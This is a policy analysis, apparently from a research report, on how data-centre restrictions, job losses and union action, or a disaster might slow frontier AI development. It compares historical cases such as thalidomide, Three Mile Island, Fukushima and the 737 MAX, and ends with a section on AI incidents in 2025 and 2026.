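| Route | Likely delay | Who feels it most | Displacement abroad | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and planning | Weeks from one site; a year or more if most states act | Frontier companies, which need the largest sites | High, unless Washington restricts chip exports | A governor can lift a pause in a day, but lost construction time takes longer to recover |
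| Copyright | None so far; months if a court destroys a model | Small companies | High | A higher court or Congress can change the rule |
| Liability | Days or weeks of extra testing under present proposals | Small companies, unless the law has a size threshold | Low, since foreign sellers are also liable | Legislators can cap damages |
| Compulsory insurance | Indefinite if nobody sells cover | Depends on the threshold | Moderate | Legislators can lower the required cover |

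Of these routes, only electricity and planning restrictions already fall most heavily on frontier AI. New York's threshold exempts small sites, such as a 15-megawatt project that RCBizJournal (2026) described, although the local planning board has demanded a deeper environmental review of that project anyway. Liability seems less likely to push AI development elsewhere, but a court judgment has little effect on a Chinese developer with no assets in the country where it was issued.

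Measures that look easy to reverse can still last. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. It never did, and the ban was still in force nearly half a century later. New York's pause also ends only when officials finish a task.

### Is this an honest way to slow AI?

Most opponents of data centres do care about water and bills, and opposing a site for two reasons is not deceptive if the person admits to both. But somebody who fights a data centre over its water use while really fearing superintelligence could be accused of deceiving the neighbours. The deception could also backfire, since campaigners for AI safety depend on the public believing their warnings.

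Some politicians openly present restrictions on data centres as a way to slow AI. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez want a federal moratorium on AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2026) states that the moratorium would "slow down the development of AI". According to Long and Webb, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also endorsed a federal moratorium.

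However, the reason a state gives for a restriction can affect whether it survives in court. Only the federal government may regulate the safety of nuclear plants, so when utilities challenged California's ban on new plants, they argued that its real purpose was safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the ban because the state had given an economic reason, and the justices declined to look for another motive. If Congress stopped states from regulating AI safety, a state might still be able to refuse data centres to protect its grid, but the refusal would be harder to defend if the governor had announced that the aim was to slow AI.

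The objection that these measures are badly targeted is more convincing. A data centre may store hospital records or stream films, and blocking it does not affect chips already running elsewhere. Blocking data centres also slows only American construction. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Supporters can reply that a clumsy measure is better than a precise one that cannot pass. That is fair if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer, but a zoning board cannot require anyone to do so.

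AI companies could also give the neighbours what they want. In March, several signed pledges at the White House to build, bring or buy their own power so that households would not pay for it. If they keep those pledges and bills stop rising, much of the local opposition may fade, which would leave the people who joined it to slow AI without most of their allies.

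## Would job losses lead voters and unions to demand a slowdown?

Fear of unemployment could win a slowdown broader and more lasting support than concern about electricity bills does. But AI would first have to take many people's jobs, and those people would have to blame AI, organise, and demand slower development rather than money, retraining or rules about AI at work. So far the job losses look small, and American unions mostly ask for those alternatives.

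### Has AI cost many people their jobs?

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean the job market improved, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labour force shrank by a million over the year, and employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). However, one economist quoted by Carbonaro blames the shortage of workers on ageing and lower immigration, which have little to do with AI.

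*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on job losses, using records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms in the data grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth where a model could do the most work.

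Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three, leaving it 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT existed. But the declines occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist them, which would be odd if the cause were interest rates or remote work.

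Other research has found smaller effects. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reported no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though it found signs of slower hiring of young workers. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found fairly stable employment in exposed occupations. The Dallas Fed calculated that if every job lost among young, highly exposed workers had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points (about 170,000 people) since November 2022. In the recession that began in December 2007, the rate rose by five percentage points in under two years.

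Employers' announcements sound more alarming. Employers cited AI as the reason for 142,393 planned job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up 160% from the same period of 2025 (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That was about a fifth of the 692,510 cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and that total was 41% lower than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). In November the share rose to 28%, and insurers and makers of consumer products cited AI, as did technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). These figures may overstate AI's role, because a company may prefer to tell investors that it is automating rather than that its sales are falling.

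Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, with little change in departures. This probably weakens the political effect. When a factory closes, hundreds of people share a grievance at once and may already have a union. A graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason and has no colleagues to organise with. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and the share is much lower among the software developers and office staff whose work is most exposed to AI.

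### Do people blame AI?

Far more people expect AI to reduce job opportunities than worry about losing their own job. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Among employed people, 30% worried that it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a higher figure, 41%, when it asked about losing a job or having hours cut. In a poll for a progressive group, described in Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 62% of working-class voters were concerned that AI would affect them or people close to them.

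Even before the current AI boom, more people feared automation's effect on jobs across the country than on their own. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024), based on research first released in 2022, found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw automation as a major threat to employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. People became less concerned when given scientific findings about the likely effects, so some of this fear may be shallow.

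It is hard to say how much worry about jobs drives general pessimism about AI, because the published results mostly compare groups, not individuals. Quinnipiac's results by age suggest a weak link. Generation Z was more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer jobs (81% against 66%) but slightly less likely to be concerned about AI (78% against 82%). In Annenberg's survey, by contrast, Democrats were both more worried than Republicans about their own work (50% against 32%) and more likely to want regulation, though they might want more regulation whatever happened to their jobs.

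Fear of job losses doesn't make people reject AI outright either. In the March 2026 Ipsos poll that Public Citizen cites, almost 75% of Americans wanted the government to act against job losses from AI, but 76% thought people needed to keep up with AI. Since two-thirds wanted AI slowed, at least 42% must have wanted a slowdown while also thinking people needed to keep up.

People who lose work to automation may not blame the technology or the companies that use it. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) showed Americans a story about automation and found that it did not increase their support for government intervention. Respondents did not think automation was especially unfair to workers, and they thought firms were justified in automating. Workers may blame foreigners instead. Using a 2016 national survey, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that American workers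 at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want limits on immigration.

### What do worried workers ask for?

In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing whether people who fear for their jobs would demand a slowdown. They surveyed workers in Spain about their tasks, their worries about technology and the policies they wanted. They also prompted a randomly chosen group to think about technological change at work, then compared its answers with those of a control group and a group prompted to think about other problems at work. Workers who worried about technology wanted the government to slow it down, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

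This is the best evidence for the whole argument. But the worried workers were a minority, and most people in the survey welcomed new technology at work and did not want to slow it. Large-scale job losses could make that minority much bigger. Spanish politicians had also barely begun to debate the subject, so respondents' views may have been easy to change.

Experiments elsewhere have had different results. When the economists Golin and Rauh told workers how likely automation was to replace them, the workers said they were more likely to join a union but no more likely to retrain. The information also increased support for redistribution, according to the summary in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025). In three US experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang convinced workers that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration did not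 change.

The effects tend to be modest where researchers report their size. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, found that among British workers who valued community most, those who believed more strongly that AI would replace their job were also more supportive of redistribution. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile.

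Job losses may change votes more than they change policy views, though not necessarily in a direction that helps a slowdown. Carl Benedikt Frey and two colleagues estimated in 2018 that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to industrial robots had not grown in the preceding years. Thomas Kurer, who followed the same people over time in three rich democracies, found in 2020 that a sense of relative decline pushed people towards right-wing populist parties more than poverty did. Those parties have usually campaigned against immigration and hardly ever against robots.

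Most of these studies concern robots or office software from before ChatGPT, and "slowing technology" in them means slowing its adoption in workplaces. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, measures support for both redistribution and AI regulation, so it should be a more direct test. Broad support for restricting automation has also existed for years with little effect. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of Americans favoured limiting workplace automation to dangerous or unhealthy jobs, but Congress never passed such a limit.

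### What workers have won by stopping work

Dockworkers have had more success than voters. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They settled on wages first and on automation in January 2025, a week before they could have struck again. Their contract, which runs until 2030, prohibits fully automated equipment and attaches job guarantees to semi-automated equipment. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took their side, writing that the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm it does to workers. So he could still side with a union against automation even though he opposes slowing AI.

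West Coast dockworkers made the opposite choice in 1960, letting employers mechanise in exchange for about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Both groups had the same bargaining power, since ships cannot easily go elsewhere.

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. The writers won a rule that studios could not require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work, and the actors won the right to consent to and be paid for digital copies of themselves. Studios had to bargain because they could not make most films without these people. But the contracts did not bind AI developers, and OpenAI showed its video generator Sora three months after the actors' strike ended.

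The developers' own researchers and engineers are the main workers who could stop frontier training by refusing to work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. A similar threat over the pace of development would be very powerful but legally riskier than an ordinary strike, because US labour law protects strikes over pay and conditions more clearly than strikes over what a company makes. Electricians could delay new data centres, but they are among the workers who gain most from building them.

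### Why limits at work need not slow training

A union contract that keeps AI out of a newsroom or a port has almost no effect on a training run, because the developer can sell to other customers. Many such limits together could reduce expected revenue enough to make investors cautious, but only if they covered a large part of the economy.

AI developers' own workplaces are an exception. Barring developers from using new models in their own research, as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does, would slow progress directly. But ordinary unions have no members at these companies to bargain for.

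A pause in training would also do little for most threatened workers at first, because employers are still learning to use the models they have. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and existing technology may well be enough for much of that reduction. Workers who care only about keeping their jobs therefore have good reason to ask for limits on how AI is used before limits on its development.

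### What unions want now

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, adopted its AI programme in June. AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) lists demands for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training, transparency, a say for workers in AI research and a stronger safety net. The federation wants workers to decide "how and whether" companies develop AI, which could in principle justify a halt, but the programme does not include a pause.

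Union leaders at the same convention rejected even the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium on data centres, according to *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026). They did so mostly because data centres provide construction work. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July, while other private non-residential building had fallen by nearly 8% in the year to June. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes construction unions helping technology companies counter local opposition.

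Other unions are less comfortable. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union OPEIU, argued in September that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. The public employees' union AFSCME complained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that officials were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services. The American Federation of Teachers, with 1.8 million members, has taken money and training from AI companies but called in May for restrictions on AI tools for students (Sparks 2026). Its president, Randi Weingarten, still opposes a national moratorium on data centres.

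Legislators have mostly offered information and rights at work:

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, Josh Hawley (R) and Mark Warner (D) | Make large employers report layoffs due to AI | Introduced November 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act, which the AFL-CIO supports | Give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness | Reintroduced April 2025 |
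| California SB 7 | Stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers | Governor vetoed it, October 2025 |
| California AB 2286, which the Teamsters supported | Require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |

The truck bill would have slowed the adoption of a technology, but none of the four would delay a frontier training run. The programme in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* wouldn't delay one either. That paper is part of a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute that also covers unemployment insurance.

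Unions could change their position if employers began dismissing experienced union members in large numbers, or if the construction boom ended and left the building trades with less to lose. Fear of AI itself might also move them before job losses do, and it could justify slower development even without such losses. In September, Weingarten warned that rogue AI agents could dominate or even extinguish humanity and asked policymakers to act, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

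## Which past disasters abruptly changed technology regulation, and why?

A disaster can change the law within weeks, whereas worry about jobs builds up over years. Most disasters do not have this effect, and some notable restrictions on technology began before anyone was harmed.

### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments take up an issue when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes these as separate "streams", because a proposal can exist for years before anyone in power cares about the problem it would solve. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when the streams meet. The window usually closes quickly, so the people who use it best already have a proposal and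 can present it as the answer to whatever has just gone wrong.

Because getting attention for a problem is easier than passing a law, later scholars split Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window, in which a problem leads to a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal's supporters have to find the votes. Vetoes and party numbers matter mainly in the decision window.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see which ones change policy. Signé summarises the main finding, which is that a disaster is more likely to create an opportunity for policy change if the public already takes an interest in the subject, the cause and the harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to press for change. The kind of disaster also matters. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland credits the 1994 Northridge earthquake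 in California with changing policy, but names only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had as much influence on state policy.

These theories explain laws better than they predict them. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) reports a common complaint that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. A historian can nearly always find a policy window after a law passes, and can say that none opened if the law fails.

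### Thalidomide and a bill that had stalled

*The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts how a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed 105 people in 1937. The US Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. But according to *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company could still sell a new drug if the agency did not act within 60 days. The company also did not have to prove that the drug worked.

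Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much. He proposed a bill to hold down prices and make companies prove that their drugs were effective. By early summer 1962 he was losing. Morton Mintz, then a reporter at *The Washington Post*, recalled in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill at a meeting kept secret from him.

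Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries recommended for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects, many of them missing or shortened limbs, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. A German paediatrician raised the alarm in November 1961, and many countries had banned the drug by the following March. The drug was not on sale in the United States at the time because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety. But the company had already given 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 American doctors as an "experimental" drug. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women.

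One of Kefauver's aides tipped off the *Post* about Kelsey, and Mintz's article appeared on 15 July 1962. Kefauver brought back his bill with new safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both chambers passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article appeared.

The law required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in controlled studies and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA's approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46 a year to about 16 a year in the following decade. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over those years, so the law probably doesn't account for the whole fall.

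Kefauver's earlier bill shaped much of what Congress passed after thalidomide. The drug worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness was not an obvious response, but Congress adopted the requirement because it was already in the bill. *Orphans in the Market* explains that legislators also removed most of the price measures, which the industry disliked most. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland found a worse mismatch between disaster and response after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress moved the federal disaster agency into a new security department, although emergency crews had coped fairly well that day, and the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

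The number of victims does not explain how fast governments acted. The FDA counts 17 American children born with defects linked to thalidomide. Britain had hundreds, but *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that the country's new medicines law came into force only in 1971. West Germany had thousands and passed a comparable law in 1976. The United States had a head start because Kefauver had already held three years of hearings.

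The same disaster delayed the regulation of medical devices. Congress had been planning to regulate them, but it put them aside to concentrate on drugs and didn't return to them for 14 years. Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said in an interview quoted in MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023) that legislators had expected to return to devices the next year.

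### Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* argues that the rise in costs and the slowdown in construction were already well under way, and that the accident at most accelerated them.

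On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Very little radiation escaped, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its own history that two decades of studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

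The NRC stopped issuing operating licences, which it could do without Congress. It allowed limited testing at new plants again in February 1980, granted a full-power licence that August, and granted more than 40 others over the next nine years. It also tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

Congress came close to going further. Representative Edward Markey proposed a six-month moratorium on permits to build new reactors, and a House committee approved it in May. The Speaker, Thomas O'Neill, said he "would be very surprised if it didn't pass", as *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants* reported. The House rejected it 254 to 135 on 29 November. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* notes that the Carter administration opposed the measure, which would have affected at most eight plants. The NRC had also paused construction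 permits on its own, so a vote for the moratorium was partly symbolic. In terms of the two-window theory, the accident opened the agenda window but not the decision window.

The NRC's emergency-planning rules relied on the cooperation of state governments, which unintentionally gave governors something close to a veto. New York refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to run it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. The NRC then changed its rules so that it no longer needed the state's help, and licensed Seabrook in 1990.

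### Chernobyl, in the United States and Italy

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was far worse, spreading radioactive material across the Soviet Union and much of Europe. 78% of Americans polled that May opposed building more reactors, but the United States still imposed no ban. The industry could correctly argue that American reactors had an entirely different design, and a ban on new orders would have had little effect because utilities had not placed any since 1978.

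Italy gave up nuclear power. Its parliament had adopted a plan to expand nuclear capacity only a month before the accident, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*. But the small Radical Party and others had been calling for a referendum since the late 1970s, and fear of the radioactive cloud gave them allies. The Socialists and Communists, which had traditionally supported nuclear power, joined the campaign against it, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The Christian Democrats, who led the government, feared losing votes and left the matter to individual conscience.

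In November 1987, about 80% of voters in Italy chose to abolish the laws that helped companies build nuclear plants. The vote did not require anyone to close a plant, but the government blocked those under construction and wound down those in use. It could do this because nuclear power supplied less than 5% of the country's electricity. France, which by then got about 70% of its electricity from reactors, kept building them.

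Italy's exit from nuclear power lasted nearly four decades. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, about 94% of voters rejected a plan for new reactors (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Four Decades after Chernobyl, a Generational Divide Reshapes Italy's Nuclear Debate*). In September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a law preparing for nuclear power's return (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026), by 81 votes to 51 (World Nuclear News, *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, 2026).

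### Fukushima in Germany, Japan and China

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Germany, Japan and China all responded to the same accident, so the differences between their responses must come mostly from conditions within each country.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany could return to a plan it had only just abandoned. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension, and the next day she announced that the seven oldest reactors would close for three months. Later that month her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed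 for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022, although the accident had harmed nobody in Germany. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident without passing a law requiring it. Each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom the utility needed local consent to restart it. After the accident, governors and mayors withheld that consent, and the last reactor stopped in May 2012. Two reactors later ran for about a year, then none ran until August 2015. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity, and replacing it with imported gas, coal and oil was very expensive. The government that took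 office in December 2012 wanted to restart the reactors, but by the end of 2024, 14 of the 54 had restarted, under a new regulator with stricter standards.

China suspended approvals for new reactors five days after the tsunami and ordered safety inspections. It let work continue on more than 20 reactors already under construction, and it resumed approvals in October 2012. The country had 13 working reactors at the time of the accident and more than 50 by 2024. Electricity demand was growing fast, state companies were building the plants, and opponents could not vote officials out.

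### The 737 MAX

American law already let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ground an aircraft by emergency order. The FAA was used to trusting manufacturers and had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and let the MAX keep flying. Soon afterwards, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

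On 10 March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA had insisted that it saw no reason for a grounding, but it followed on 13 March, when satellite data showed that the two aircraft had moved in similar ways before crashing. The US grounding lasted 20 months, while Boeing rewrote the software and regulators reviewed it. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers.

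Boeing was one of America's largest exporters and had great influence in Washington, but that delayed the grounding of the MAX by only a few days after the second crash. By then the cause looked much clearer, and foreign regulators had already acted. The grounding was also bearable for passengers, since fewer than 400 MAXs were in service worldwide and airlines could use other aircraft on many of their routes.

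### Two pauses that came first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, and no law covered the work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

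The pause mostly ended seven months later. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead under precautions suited to the risk, although a few should still wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded. The agency began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared. The pause was relatively easy to organise because the field was small, much of the American work depended on public money, and nobody was yet selling a product.

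In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories may have exposed dozens of their workers to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. Nobody fell ill. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

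The policy initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH exempted ten of them over the next three years. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals individually. The pause had never applied to foreign or privately funded laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, after years of argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

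### Disasters that changed little

In 1975 a technician checking for air leaks with a candle accidentally set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. According to the NRC, it drew new attention to fire prevention, but it had none of the political effect of Three Mile Island four years later.

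A gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Two years later, the US Congress required companies to disclose the dangerous chemicals they stored. It did not ban the chemical that had leaked, and a plant in West Virginia kept making it for another 25 years.

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest accidental oil spill at sea. The government suspended deepwater drilling in May. A judge blocked the order in June, officials issued a revised one in July, and they lifted it in October. The government tightened drilling regulations, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. Congress had done much more after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, although that accident killed sea birds and otters rather than people. Seventeen months later, it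 passed a law to phase out single-hull tankers. Legislators had been debating oil spill bills since the 1970s, so they already had drafts to work from.

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit freezes free, but it did not pass a general data security law in the following years, although members had introduced many bills.

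Histories of regulation tend to leave out accidents that changed nothing, and this distorts their conclusions. Suppose that 100 serious accidents happen and five of them lead to new restrictions. All five had visible victims, but so did 60 of the others. A historian who studied only the five might expect the next accident with visible victims to change the law. Yet only 5 of the 65 accidents with visible victims, or about 8%, led to new restrictions. Including famous cases like Deepwater Horizon helps a little, but most accidents that change nothing never become famous.

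### Five conditions compared

The scores below are rough judgements. "Ready proposal" includes a legal power that officials could use at once, and "substitutes" means that people could tolerate going without the restricted technology.

| Case | Visible victims | Clear cause | Ready proposal | Substitutes | Industry | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Lasting law within three months |
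| Browns Ferry | No | Yes | No | Yes | Weakening | More attention to fires |
| Three Mile Island | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakening | Licensing pause of about 11 months; stricter rules |
| Chernobyl, US | Abroad | Yes, but a foreign design | No | Yes | Weak | No ban |
| Chernobyl, Italy | Abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Complete exit |
| Bhopal, US | Abroad | Disputed | No | Partly | Strong | Disclosure law |
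| *Exxon Valdez* | Wildlife | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | Lasting law within 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Yes | For a pause only | Partly | Strong | Pause of about five months |
| Fukushima, Germany | Abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly strong | Complete exit |
| Fukushima, Japan | Yes | Yes | For a pause only | Expensive | Strong | Full shutdown, partly reversed |
| Fukushima, China | Abroad | Yes | For a pause only | Partly | Strong | Approvals paused for 19 months |
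| Equifax | Hard to see | Yes | Yes | No | Strong | Free credit freezes |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes, after the second crash | Yes | Yes | Strong | Grounded for 20 months |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Hypothetical | Yes | Partly | Hardly any | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Virus research | None | Hypothetical | Yes | Partly | Hardly any | Three-year funding pause, then reviews |

Nearly all the disasters had a clear cause, so having one doesn't explain why only some of them abruptly changed regulation. The strength of the industry matters less than one might expect. Drug companies, oil shippers and Boeing were all powerful but failed to prevent stricter regulation, although the drug companies did escape price controls. The two pauses that came before any disaster differ because almost nobody's profits depended on the research.

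These disasters seem to have changed regulation most when visible victims, a ready proposal and tolerable substitutes were all present. Thalidomide, *Exxon Valdez*, the 737 MAX, Chernobyl in Italy and Fukushima in Germany had all three, and each led to a major restriction. The other disasters lacked at least one and mostly led to short pauses, disclosure or better safety rules. Japan's nuclear shutdown was drastic, but the country began to reverse it once the cost of replacing the electricity became clear.

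This is weak evidence. Five conditions can form 31 combinations, so it would be surprising if none of them fitted 15 cases. The cases also aren't independent, because seven concern nuclear power and three of those concern the same accident. The scores come from someone who already knew the outcomes, and changing a single score can break the pattern. For example, Fukushima's most visible victims were evacuees. About 144,000 people also evacuated after Three Mile Island, though only for a few days. If they count as visible victims too, Three Mile Island met all three conditions and still did not produce a ban.

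## Which AI incidents or warning signs could make a pause possible?

Earlier disasters led to the strictest responses when there were visible victims, a ready proposal and tolerable substitutes for what was being restricted. No AI incident has yet had all three. But AI alarmed politicians several times in 2026, and their responses give some idea of what a worse incident might lead to.

AI incidents in 2025 had very little political effect. On 1 January, a soldier who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. OpenAI said the chatbot had only given him information already on the internet. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations with little human help. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,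 told him he was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Neither incident led to a federal law.

### Four alarms in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Less than two months later, President Trump signed his order on voluntary vetting of new models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited Mythos as proof that disclosure laws, which Anthropic had mostly supported until then, were no longer enough, though he also had a commercial reason to call the model powerful. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The Mythos announcement, Trump's order and Amodei's proposal did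 not delay any training runs.

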